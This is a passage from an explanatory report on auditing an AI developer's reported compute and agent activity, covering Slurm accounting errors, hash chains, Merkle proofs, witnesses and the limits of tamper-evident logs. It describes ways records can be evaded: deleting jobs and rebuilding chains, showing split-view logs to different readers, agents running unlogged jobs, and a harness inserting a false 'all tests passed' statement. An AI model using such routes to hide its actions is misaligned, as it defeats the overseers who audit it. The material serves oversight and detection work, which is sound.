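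Finally, the auditor checks any handling of the data after the export. An Excel sheet holds at most 1,048,576 rows, so a list of 5 million jobs will not fit. The analyst has probably added up the jobs by team or by day first, and the auditor has to test that step too by comparing the analyst's subtotals with their own. The auditor also looks for hidden rows and for typed numbers where a formula should be, and asks about every adjustment. For example, subtracting 200,000 hours for failed jobs would be wrong under the criteria used here, because a failed job occupies its chips for as long as it runs.

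### Tracing jobs in both directions

Rerunning the query shows that the developer added up the records correctly, but not that the records are true. To check the records themselves, the auditor traces individual jobs. As BDO explains, tracing from the report back to the source tests accuracy, while tracing from the source to the report tests completeness.

To trace the figure backwards, the auditor picks jobs from the list behind the 38.0 million hours and looks for evidence that each one happened as recorded. For the 64-chip job, the evidence could be its output files, the logs on its eight machines, and the engineer's account of its purpose. Job sizes vary enormously, so it makes sense to check the largest ones individually. If 1,000 jobs account for 24 million of the hours, the auditor could examine all 1,000 and take a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because the PCAOB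 does not allow auditors to project results from items chosen for their size onto the others.

Tracing forwards is harder, because the auditor must start from something other than the list being tested. Picking jobs from the accounting database and finding them in the report tests only the extraction, since the auditor cannot pick a job that never reached the database. It would be better to start with the machines by choosing a chip and an hour at random, such as the third chip in machine 812 at 14:00 on 3 September. The auditor could then check the machine's own logs for what was running and look for a matching job. If nothing was running, the chip should appear as idle or out of service.

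This method gives every chip-hour the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone recorded a job for it. If 2% of the cluster's capacity went to jobs missing from the database, an auditor who checked 150 random chip-hours would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of hitting at least one of those jobs. This assumes the machines' logs are accurate, but an administrator who hid the jobs may have had access to those logs too.

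### Checking the hours against capacity

Each of the 20,000 chips exists for 2,208 hours in the quarter, so the auditor can ask where all 44.16 million hours went. Slurm has a report for this. SchedMD's *sreport* sorts a cluster's time into several categories, and the invented developer's figures might be:

| Category | Accelerator-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Allocated to jobs | 38.00 |
| Reserved for a team, but not running a job | 0.40 |
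| Out of service because of faults | 1.40 |
| Out of service for planned maintenance | 0.60 |
| Free, but held for jobs waiting to start | 1.10 |
| Idle | 2.66 |
| Total | 44.16 |

Slurm combines the first two rows into one "allocated" figure, here 38.40 million. The job records add up to 38.00 million, and an auditor who did not know about reservations might mistake the difference for an error. The report counts ordinary processors unless the analyst asks for GPUs. Its layout can also mislead. The example in SchedMD's manual has two columns headed "Planned", both showing 239, and the row adds up to its stated total only if the reader ignores one of them.

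The check is good at finding recorded usage that exceeds what the cluster could supply. SchedMD's *Ticket 3960* (2017), a customer's request for help, includes an error message from a cluster with 9,600 processors. In one hour they could supply 9,600 × 3,600 = 34,560,000 processor-seconds, but Slurm had counted 34,765,152, as if the cluster had 57 more processors. An excess can occur without anyone inflating the usage. For example, if staff take a chip out of service while a job still holds it, Slurm counts it as both allocated and out of service until the job ends.

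The table is much worse at revealing missing hours. Slurm defines idle time as whatever is left after the other categories, so the table will add up to 44.16 million almost regardless of what is in the records. Suppose an administrator deletes jobs worth 1 million accelerator-hours. Slurm builds its capacity report from hourly, daily and monthly summaries, which at first still include the deleted jobs. The summaries show 38.40 million allocated hours while the job records and reservations add up to only 37.40 million, so the auditor can see the discrepancy. But if Slurm later recalculates the summaries, as it does during some repairs, the missing million becomes idle time and all the totals agree.

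The auditor should therefore seek separate evidence for the idle figure, such as electricity readings or the random checks of machines described above. Records kept by outsiders could also help. The auditor also needs to count the chips independently, since an undeclared cluster would not appear in the table.

### How honest records mislead

Most wrong totals probably come from ordinary faults and misunderstandings, and restarts cause several of them. Suppose a job on 256 chips runs for ten hours, crashes, restarts under the same ID and finishes after another 20 hours. It used 256 × 30 = 7,680 accelerator-hours. By default, Slurm's sacct command shows only the latest run, so the analyst would count 5,120, which is a third too low. If the analyst then exported all the runs and added them to the earlier list, the latest run would count twice and the total would be 12,800. Slurm can also list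 a job's steps in separate rows beneath the job, so adding up every row counts the same accelerator-hours more than once.

Sometimes Slurm does not record that a job has ended. The controller stores messages meant for the database program when it cannot reach that program, but only up to a limit. According to a support reply in SchedMD's *Ticket 21698* (2024), Slurm by default discards messages once the store is full, starting with the least important kinds. Staff can have the controller stop instead, which protects the records but interrupts the scheduling of new jobs. A company in a hurry to train models may well prefer to lose some records.

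A lost message can leave a finished job recorded as still running. In SchedMD's *Ticket 5195* (2018), a university computing group reported 300 jobs that sacct showed as running although they had left the queue. Such a job keeps accumulating hours while other jobs use the same chips, so those hours are counted twice. Slurm's repair sets the job's end time to the latest of the times at which it was submitted, became eligible to run and started, which does not recover the true end time. A job that held 256 chips for ten hours would then appear to have taken no time, and 2,560 accelerator-hours would be missing from the record. The auditor should ask for a list of these repairs and estimate the real hours from other logs. They can also search for any machine that seems to have run two jobs at once when the rules allowed only one.

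Jobs that cross the end of the quarter matter more for AI developers than for most companies, because a single training run can be very large. A run that used 5,000 chips from the start of 21 September to the end of 10 October would take 2.4 million accelerator-hours over 20 days, half of them in September. A query that selects jobs by end date would leave out the whole run and understate the quarter by 1.2 million hours, or about 3% of the reported total. A query that finds every job active in the quarter but counts its full length would overstate the quarter by the same amount. Slurm can cut each job's start and end times to fit the chosen dates, but the analyst has to turn that option on.

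A missing cluster is harder to notice. Several clusters can send their records to one database, and the option to include all clusters covers only the clusters that send records there. If 2,000 of the 20,000 chips belonged to a cluster with a separate database, the central database would show a capacity of 39.74 million accelerator-hours instead of 44.16 million. The reported 38.0 million would then mean the other 18,000 chips were in use 96% of the time. That rate would make an auditor suspicious, but a busy company could reach it.

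### Why hours allocated differ from computation performed

An idle chip counts the same as a busy one, so an engineer who keeps an eight-chip session open from 18:00 on Friday to 09:00 on Monday uses 504 accelerator-hours, even if they ran only one short test. Chips also sit idle while a program loads data or other machines in the job catch up. When Slurm suspends a job, it releases the CPUs for other work but not the GPUs. The criteria should state whether those paused hours count. On a plain reading of "allocated" they do, since nobody else can use the chips.

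To get from hours to arithmetic, the auditor needs two more numbers:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

If each chip in the example job can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the program achieved 40% of that, the job performed 64 × 9,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10% it would have performed about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the scheduler record would be the same. For the quarter, 38.0 million hours on such chips would come to about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% and 4.1 × 10²⁵ at 30%.

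The auditor can look up a chip's peak speed if the records identify the model. The share of that speed a job achieved is harder to establish. Slurm can collect readings of how busy the GPUs were, but only if staff have set it up to do so, and its capacity report shows zeros for these readings even where sacct has them. The usual reading also measures the share of time the chip was running any program, so a chip can be 100% busy while doing a small fraction of the arithmetic it is capable of. Energy use is another clue, because a chip draws far more power when it is working hard than when it is waiting. SchedMD cautions that Slurm's energy figure for a job is right only if no other job was using the same machines.

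For large training runs, the training program's log of how much data it processed may be a better source. An engineer can use it to estimate the number of arithmetic operations. These logs come from the research team rather than the scheduler, so the auditor would have to test a second set of systems before relying on them.

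## How do hashes and append-only logs expose later edits?

Access tests show who could have changed a scheduler record, but not whether anyone did. Hashing can reveal a change if someone outside the company holds a few bytes of hash data from before it was made.

SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, turns data of any length into 32 bytes. It is quick to compute, and nobody has published a way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

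### Chaining the records

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, such as a row of zeros. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) uses this formula in a design for logging which actions a control program let AI agents take.

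Suppose an administrator wants the 64-chip job from August to look smaller, and changes 64 chips to 6. This is the effect on four neighbouring entries, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones:

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job 4417301, 8 chips, 3 hours | 5b1e | 5b1e |
| 2 | Job 4417302, 64 chips (now 6), 2.5 hours | c07a | 91d4 |
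| 3 | Job 4417303, 16 chips, 1 hour | 2f96 | e83b |
| 4 | Job 4417304, 128 chips, 6 hours | 7d42 | 06af |

Every hash from entry 2 onwards is different, although the records in entries 3 and 4 are the same as before. Deleting the job or swapping it with its neighbour would also change the later hashes. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the records and compares it with the stored hashes will find the first mismatch at entry 2.

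The software has to turn a record into the same bytes every time. If one program writes "64" and another "64.0", or puts the same fields in a different order, the hashes will differ and the record will look tampered with to the auditor even though nobody altered it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that avoids this problem with a strict binary format.

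Staff also need a way to correct honest mistakes. If Slurm loses a job's end time, for example, they should add a new entry that corrects the old one, so that the auditor can see both.

### Why someone else must hold a checkpoint

An administrator who can write to the whole chain can recompute it. In the Python prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested, adding an entry took about 48 microseconds, so rebuilding a chain of 5 million entries would take about four minutes. The new chain would be consistent and would show no sign of the old one. Changing the last entry is even easier because no later hash depends on it. When the researchers tried edits at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, the chain alone exposed nine and missed the one at the end.

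The solution is to send out checkpoints, each containing the number of entries so far, the latest hash and the developer's signature. Suppose the auditor receives one at noon on 12 August, 20 minutes after the 64-chip job ended. If somebody changes the job's record in September and rebuilds the chain, the records will no longer produce the hash that the auditor holds. The developer cannot easily disown that hash, because it signed the checkpoint.

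Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, worked out the idea for a related problem: proving when a document was written, even if the service that stamped the date was willing to lie. The client sends the service only a hash of the document. The service replies with a signed certificate that includes the time of the request and data from the previous certificate, and later tells the client who made the next request. The service can't insert a back-dated document afterwards, because other clients already hold the certificates on either side. The only remaining fraud is to invent a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust anyone who checks it.

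Publishing the latest hash makes that fraud much harder. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and has printed its current hash in *The New York Times*. An invented chain would have to lead to a hash already printed in newspapers that libraries hold.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers a logging machine that an attacker might take over between its contacts with a trusted machine. The two machines start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine uses its current key to compute a code that nobody can produce without that key. It then replaces the key with the key's hash, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and destroys the old one. The hash cannot be reversed, so an attacker who takes over at 15:00 gets the 15:00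 key but cannot forge codes for that morning's entries, a property called "forward security".

This would stop an engineer who gained control of the logging machine in September from rewriting July's entries, provided the machine had destroyed its earlier keys. A developer that planned to cheat from the start could still rewrite entries if it had kept a copy of the first key. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. An outside checkpoint protects against a dishonest company as well as a dishonest engineer, but only for the entries it already covers.

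More frequent checkpoints therefore leave the developer less time to change records undetected. If it sends only one, on 30 September, it can rewrite July's records at any time until then. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft internet standard, would require operators who publish checkpoints to declare the longest gap they will leave between them, so that a missing checkpoint is itself a warning. The time available for undetected changes is then the declared gap plus any delay in delivery. With hourly checkpoints, the invented developer would send 2,208 in the quarter, with about 2,260 jobs between one and the next. The auditor could then find the first checkpoint that doesn't match the records and search only the jobs logged since the previous one.

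Mih also wants operators to add each record when it is created, not in a batch at the end of the period. A checkpoint can prove that a record existed by a certain time, but not that it was written promptly. For job records, the scheduler should add an entry as soon as a job ends.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

To check one job against a hash chain, a reader needs data about every later entry up to the next checkpoint. A Merkle tree needs much less, because it combines the hashes in pairs. With eight job records, the tree looks like this:

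```
                Root
            /          \
          E              F
        /   \          /   \
       A     B        C     D
      / \   / \      / \   / \
     1   2 3   4    5   6 7   8
```

The numbers stand for the hashes of the eight records. A is the hash of hashes 1 and 2 joined together, E is the hash of A and B, and the root is the hash of E and F. The checkpoint contains the root.

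An inclusion proof lets a reader check that a record is in the tree without seeing the other seven records. For record 3, the proof consists of hashes 4, A and F. The reader hashes record 3, then hashes the result with hash 4 to get B. Next, the reader hashes A with B to get E, and E with F to get the root. If this matches the root in the checkpoint, record 3 was in the log when the developer signed the checkpoint.

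A consistency proof shows that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose the auditor holds a checkpoint from when the log had six entries, and now receives one for eight. The six-entry tree had no D, so its root was the hash of E and C. The developer sends three hashes, C, D and E, and the auditor does two calculations:

- The hash of E and C should match the old root.
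- The hash of C and D gives F, and the hash of E and F should match the new root.

E and C together cover the first six records. If both roots match, those records are the same in both logs, and the only difference is that the developer has added two more.

These proofs grow very slowly as the log grows. Eight records need three hashes because 2³ is 8. Five million is less than 2²³ (about 8.4 million), so an inclusion proof for any job in the quarter needs at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more. With a chain that linked the hashes of the records and had its only checkpoint at the end of the quarter, proving that a typical job was included would take about 2.5 million hashes, or 80 megabytes.

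*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) applied such trees to logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was present, while the paper's "history tree" needed 3 kilobytes. The paper also dropped the assumption that the log's operator starts out honest. Instead, the operator has to keep proving its good behaviour to auditors, at least one of whom is assumed to be incorruptible. The proofs work only if auditors ask for them, because an operator who knew that nobody would check a particular entry could alter it without being caught.

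The best-known use of the method is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that web browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. Companies that issue certificates submit them to the logs, and a website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the system in detail. It requires a different byte in front of the data when hashing a record than when hashing a pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could present a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as a record.

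An auditor who receives all 5 million records does not need inclusion proofs, because they can rebuild the whole tree and compare its root with the checkpoint. The short proofs are useful when a reader is allowed to see only a few records, or none.

### Different logs for different readers

A developer could keep two logs, one listing every job and one omitting a secret project. It could show the complete log to the auditor who checks its compute spending and the other to the regulator. Because the developer only appends entries to each log, every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds. The auditor and regulator can discover the deception only by comparing their checkpoints.

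Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would work against Certificate Transparency as they specify it, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms exist. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the attack by recording a second version of a log from some point onwards. Neither the chain nor the tree detected it at any of ten positions, because both versions were internally consistent. Comparing the second version with checkpoints already published from the first exposed the attack every time.

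A witness is an outside party that makes this comparison routinely. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, published by the open cryptography standards project C2SP, sets out the procedure. The log's operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a proof that it is consistent with the last one. The witness verifies the operator's signature, confirms that the proof starts from the last checkpoint it signed for this log, and checks the hashes. It saves the new checkpoint and adds its signature and the time only after these checks pass. Another C2SP document, *tlog cosignature*, defines the witness's signature as a statement that the witness checked the log's consistency.

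Suppose a witness has signed a checkpoint for 3 million jobs, and the developer then deletes one and rebuilds the tree. No valid proof connects the old root to the new one, so the witness refuses to sign. Mih would have the witness treat this failure as evidence that the log has changed, never as an error to retry. The cause may still be innocent, such as restoring the log from an old backup. The restored log will be shorter than the witness expects, and the developer must recover the missing entries from another copy before continuing.

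transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but that detecting split views takes several. A developer could show one log to the only witness and another to a reader who never asks for the witness's signature. As a participant on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, put it, a signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a split view. Another message on the Sigsum list describes a worse case, in which two readers trust completely separate groups of witnesses. The developer could then show each group its own log without anybody noticing.

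Readers can avoid this by choosing witnesses from the same list and requiring enough signatures. If there are five witnesses and each reader requires four signatures, any two readers will have at least three witnesses in common, so the developer would need at least three witnesses to sign both logs. If each reader required only three, one corrupt witness could be enough.

The operator should not be able to choose its own witnesses. Haber and Stornetta addressed this early on with a second scheme, in which the document's hash determines which clients must sign the date. If half of all clients were willing to lie and 40 had to sign, a cheater would have to try about 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) hashes to find one that selected only liars.

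Public witness networks are still small. transparency.dev counts 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, but all of them rely on a single team's reputation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists witnesses for testing and staging, with a production version still under construction. C2SP has not settled how to ensure that the people who inspect a log's contents see the same version as those who rely on it. An AI developer wouldn't have to wait for a public network, because its regulator, its auditor and a cloud provider could each run a witness. Mih does not count a witness that the developer runs itself.

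C2SP only requires a witness to keep the latest checkpoint for each log, while Mih recommends keeping all of them. Auditors will want the full set when they check records from earlier months, such as July's records in November.

### Write-once storage, timestamps and blockchains

Checkpoints reveal that records have changed or disappeared, but cannot restore them. Schneier and Kelsey note that only physical media, such as write-once discs or paper, can prevent deletion. They recall that Clifford Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason. Modern write-once storage usually relies on a device or service that blocks overwriting until a set date. Its security depends on the equipment working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach say of commercial "write only" appliances. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.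 A regulator has less reason to rely on it, since a developer that owns the device might replace it entirely.

A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an outside service that a particular hash existed at a particular time. Racioppi plans to put one on each periodic checkpoint. EU law gives "qualified" timestamps from approved providers a presumption of integrity, which could help in a court dispute. However, a service that only issues timestamps would stamp checkpoints from two conflicting logs, because it does not compare them.

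The developer could also publish its checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation this takes on a test network and used it to project prices. Publishing one checkpoint for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the same rates, the invented developer's 2,208 hourly checkpoints would cost about $15,200 on Ethereum or about $5 on the cheaper network. These prices assume fixed fees and an exchange rate of $2,500 per ether, both of which can change quickly.

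| Method | What it guards against | Whom the reader must trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Erasing or overwriting records | Whoever runs the storage | The owner may be able to replace it |
| Trusted timestamp | Back-dating a checkpoint | The timestamping service | The service will stamp two conflicting logs |
| Witnesses | Rewriting or splitting the log | Enough of the witnesses | Several independent organisations have to take part |
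| Public blockchain | Rewriting or splitting the log after publication | The blockchain's continued operation | Readers must know which account is the developer's |

The main argument for using a blockchain applies to disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that where the parties have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a witnessed log may be cheaper and simpler. They built and tested only the blockchain version, so their comparison of these methods is untested. A developer that reports to a known regulator can name its witnesses in advance, so it probably gains little from a blockchain. Whichever method it chooses, somebody still has to preserve the records, because if they are lost, the checkpoint shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

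### What the protection costs

Tamper-evident logging of job records takes very little computing time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a complete system that took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Their abstract describes the larger figures as overhead, but the detailed results show that they are totals. The test used 10,000 artificial events on a single machine. At those rates, the invented developer's 5 million jobs would take four minutes of computing over the quarter and about 2.6 gigabytes of storage.

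Making sure a record survives a crash takes much longer than hashing it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured a program that records whether AI requests comply with a policy. When the program left each signed record in memory for the operating system to save later, the median request took 142 microseconds and the program handled about 27,000 requests a second. When it waited for the disk to confirm every record, a request took 16 milliseconds and throughput fell to about 242 a second. Adding more workers did not help, because the program writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking an inclusion proof took 4 microseconds.

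The invented developer's scheduler finishes an average of 0.63 jobs a second, so even the slow mode would be more than fast enough to log them. But the slow mode could be too slow to log agents' individual actions. If 10,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would produce 1,000 events a second, about four times what it could handle. The developer would then have to save events in groups or split them among several logs. If it split them, the auditor would need to know that they had received all the logs.

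Poorly designed software can also lose the speed advantage of a tree. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) tested a program that records agents' actions on personal computers. Its proofs were as short as theory predicts, at 14 hashes or 448 bytes for 10,000 entries. But producing one took 19 milliseconds because the program first loaded every hash in the log. If that time grew in proportion to the log's size, a proof from a log of 5 million entries would take about ten seconds. The program also does not protect against someone with full control of the machine, who can stop it and rebuild the entire tree.

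None of these figures includes the overhead of recording every event in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and if an agent's actions bypass the recorder, there is no record of them to hash. Racioppi has published a plan for measuring completeness, but no results yet.

### Keeping the records secret

Developers will not want to publish their job records, which would reveal far more than their compute totals. A witness never sees the records, but a checkpoint shows how many entries the log has. A competitor could use hourly checkpoints to work out how many jobs ended each hour, and a sudden drop might suggest that one large training run was using most of the cluster. Mih mentions padding the log with dummy entries but does not specify how.

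Selective disclosure lets a reader check some records without seeing the rest. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the developer encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key. It derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, then derives the event keys from the batch key. An auditor who needs to see three events out of 1,000 receives three keys and cannot use them to work out any others. This protection depends on the two sides cooperating. If a court orders the developer to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read every event in that batch.

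Schneier and Kelsey described a similar arrangement in 1998 that also restricts access by type of entry. Each entry's encryption key depends partly on the entry's type, such as an error message or a login. If a reader who is allowed to see only errors requests the key to a login record by claiming that the record is an error, the key they receive won't decrypt it.

Hashes can leak information. A reader who has the hash of a guessable value can hash every likely answer until one matches, which is why Beshane warns that hashing does not make such values confidential. If a log contained the hash of a job's chip count, the reader would need at most 20,000 attempts, which an ordinary laptop could make in a fraction of a second. Whole records are harder to guess but may still be guessable. For example, a competitor might know the format of the records and roughly when a job ran, but not which of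 500 engineers submitted it, which of 30 teams it was for, which of 20 common chip counts it used, which minute of the hour it started in, or how many minutes it lasted, up to a limit of 600. A single graphics card could hash all 10.8 billion combinations within minutes.

Inclusion proofs make this problem worse. In the eight-entry example, the proof for record 3 contains the hash of record 4, so a reader who is entitled to see only record 3 can try to guess the contents of record 4. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and to reveal that value only to readers who may see the record. Schneier and Kelsey's design solves the problem by hashing the encrypted entry instead. Bindschaedler and colleagues hash the readable contents and do not mention adding a random value, so anyone who held their event records could probably test guesses at short or predictable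 contents.

A few records cannot prove that 5 million of them add up to 38.0 million accelerator-hours. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to attach extra information to events and combine it at each level of the tree. A developer could attach each job's accelerator-hours this way, so that every hash in the tree also covered the total of the jobs below it and the root covered the total for the quarter. A regulator could then pick jobs at random and check that the totals add up at each step from the job to the root. The check would reveal the hours of neighbouring jobs, and it would expose a false total within the tree only if one of the chosen jobs lay beneath it.

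## Why can an unaltered log still be false or incomplete?

Hashes, checkpoints and witnesses protect an entry only once it is in the log. They cannot detect an entry that was wrong from the start or an event that nobody recorded. If the invented developer's harness, the software that runs its agents, never logs a certain job, the log's hashes will still match every checkpoint, and every witness will still sign.

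Knowles (2026) reported in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. The missing actions concerned how agents were shared, authenticated, logged and published. A hash chain over that log would still have verified throughout, because these actions were never recorded in it.

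A log entry can also lack the detail needed to reconstruct the action it records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether an action appears in the record separately from whether enough detail remains to reconstruct it. A scheduler record without a chip count passes the first test but fails the second.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao works out what an auditor can conclude from imperfect records when a company claims that all of an agent's actions met a stated policy. The claim is supported if each action complied and there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope. It is contradicted if the records establish that one genuine action broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

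Zhao's example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a person must have granted permission beforehand on a separate authorisation server, and the permission must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a log, and every external email has to pass through the gateway. The records are invented for teaching:

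| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 4 March | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server holds a permission | Complied |
| Sent 6 March | The gateway delivered it, and someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log holds no permission | Broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| One with an incomplete entry | The agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
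| One missing from the agent's log | The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three | Undecidable |

Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the lost server log might have contained a permission. It is also impossible to tell whether the agent sent the missing email, because the gateway recorded only the sending account, and a person may have been using the same account. The agent's log still passes verification because its signature covers only the three emails it lists.

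### Two histories that leave the same records

Zhao also proves that some evidence can never support a claim, however clean it looks. The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may leave actions out but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

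Suppose the invented developer claims that a person approved every job of more than 1,000 chips that its agents ran. Here are two worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large jobs that agents ran | A and B, both approved | A and B, both approved, and C, which nobody approved |
| Harness log | A and B | A and B |
| Hash chain and checkpoint | Valid | Valid |
| The claim | True | False |

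An auditor who reads only the harness log sees the same records in both worlds, so R(w₁) = R(w₂), where R(w) is everything the auditor reads in world w. The verdict depends only on R, so it must also be the same in both. Since "supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, a sound rule must return "undecidable" (Zhao's lemma).

More broadly, the lemma implies that no sound rule can ever return "supported" if adding one unlogged violation to a world where the claim is true would never change the independent records that the auditor reads.

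Stronger protection for the harness log would not reveal job C. Job C changes none of the entries for A and B, so the signatures, the hash chain and even a checkpoint held by an outsider are identical whether or not job C ran. Five honest witnesses would sign the same checkpoint in either case. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence for the log's integrity and its completeness.

A similar argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's own log shows that a person approved job A, the records could be identical even if nobody did. Zhao concludes that an independent writer has to record the approval and its relevant details. For example, an approval that doesn't mention the number of chips cannot show that anyone agreed to 5,000 of them.

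Refuting the claim that every job an agent ran was approved takes much less evidence than supporting it. The claim is false if an independent record shows that an agent ran a job and a complete log of approvals contains none for that job, regardless of how many other jobs were approved or went unrecorded. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every possible unapproved job. Refuting it still requires a complete approval log, because the job's approval could be missing from an incomplete one.

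Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway's log cannot support a claim if agents can bypass the gateway. Zhao has not yet tested the method by planting violations in real records and counting how many an auditor finds.

The argument about rules also applies to totals. If nobody invented entries, the log shows that the developer used at least 38.0 million accelerator-hours, but it cannot rule out additional use that was never logged.

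The assumption that nobody invents entries is harder to defend for compute than for emails. A developer could make its agents' share look smaller by inventing jobs totaling 2 million accelerator-hours and attributing them to engineers. The total would rise to 40.0 million, still within capacity, and the agents' share would fall from 30% to 28.5%. An auditor of compute figures therefore has to look for false entries as well as missing ones.

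### How accurate are independent writers?

Zhao's proofs also assume that independent writers are accurate. The examples of such writers include systems run by other teams in the same firm, and these can be inaccurate even if everyone is honest.

One cause of an incomplete log is failure of the recorder's own equipment, which Shaw (2026) tested in *No Decision Without a Record*. The tested system decides whether each of an agent's actions may go ahead, and writes every decision to a hash chain before it answers. Over 70 runs, Shaw tried 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and full storage. A separate program then compared the chain with the clients' own list of 155,946 requests, and found that the chain contained every decision a client had received.

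Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. In five more runs, crashes erased the entries for seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All the chains still verified, because a chain that has lost its newest entries looks the same as one that never had them. An auditor who relies on such a recorder should check that setting, and who can change it, as part of the IT general controls.

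A log can also be accurate but record something other than what the auditor wants to count. Shaw's chains included 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and 4,548 decisions that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An agent set to stop when it gets no timely answer would not have acted on any of these, so counting the entries would overstate its actions. Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it, ran everything on one laptop, and tested only non-malicious failures.

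Unaltered records of agents' commands are also unreliable as lists of jobs. A harness may never dispatch a command that the model requested (*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, 2026). An agent's record shows the text it sent and the result it received, but software in between may have changed the command before it ran (*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, 2026).

Some companies deliberately accept gaps in their monitoring. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's staff and software reach AI models from several vendors. The gateway is meant to produce one usage record per request, which would make it a useful check on the agents' own logs. It rejects requests if the part that controls access fails, but lets them through if the metrics service fails, because the company does not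 want a monitoring fault to stop work. Shaw notes that the gateway's first audit queue silently lost data in production.

When any logging service goes down, an AI developer faces the same choice as when Slurm can no longer store its messages. The auditor should ask what happens to jobs during such an outage, and look for periods with suspiciously few log entries.

Finally, a log writer can record only what reaches it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes three ways to collect an agent's actions: subscribing to events from the harness, reading the harness's transcript, or placing a proxy between the agent and its tools. If an agent can submit jobs without going through the proxy, the proxy's log may omit those jobs even though every entry in it is accurate.

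### What happens when a harness writes falsely

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, investigated whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check the record of it. They first had a language model search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model had to cite the file and line for each verdict. It found no such record, and neither did a model from another vendor. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but each framework wrote its own. The other 13 kept no append-only log. People rechecked some of the study's other judgements about the frameworks, but not this one.

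The main experiment used five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug. The researchers repeated the tasks with models from three vendors, for a total of 364 runs. Their test environment kept a separate ledger of the programs that ran and what passed between the harness and the model.

In 28 further runs, a hash chain was added to the record kept by a harness called aider, and the harness was made to record the runs inaccurately. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it added a made-up statement from the model that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had hashed exactly what it wrote.

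The researchers also tested whether readers could notice false records. They copied 115 genuine records and made one change to each copy by removing, rewriting or inventing a passage. Three AI models read the originals and the copies in separate sessions. Groups of three people also read each one, and the majority decided:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Difference (percentage points) |
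|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 |
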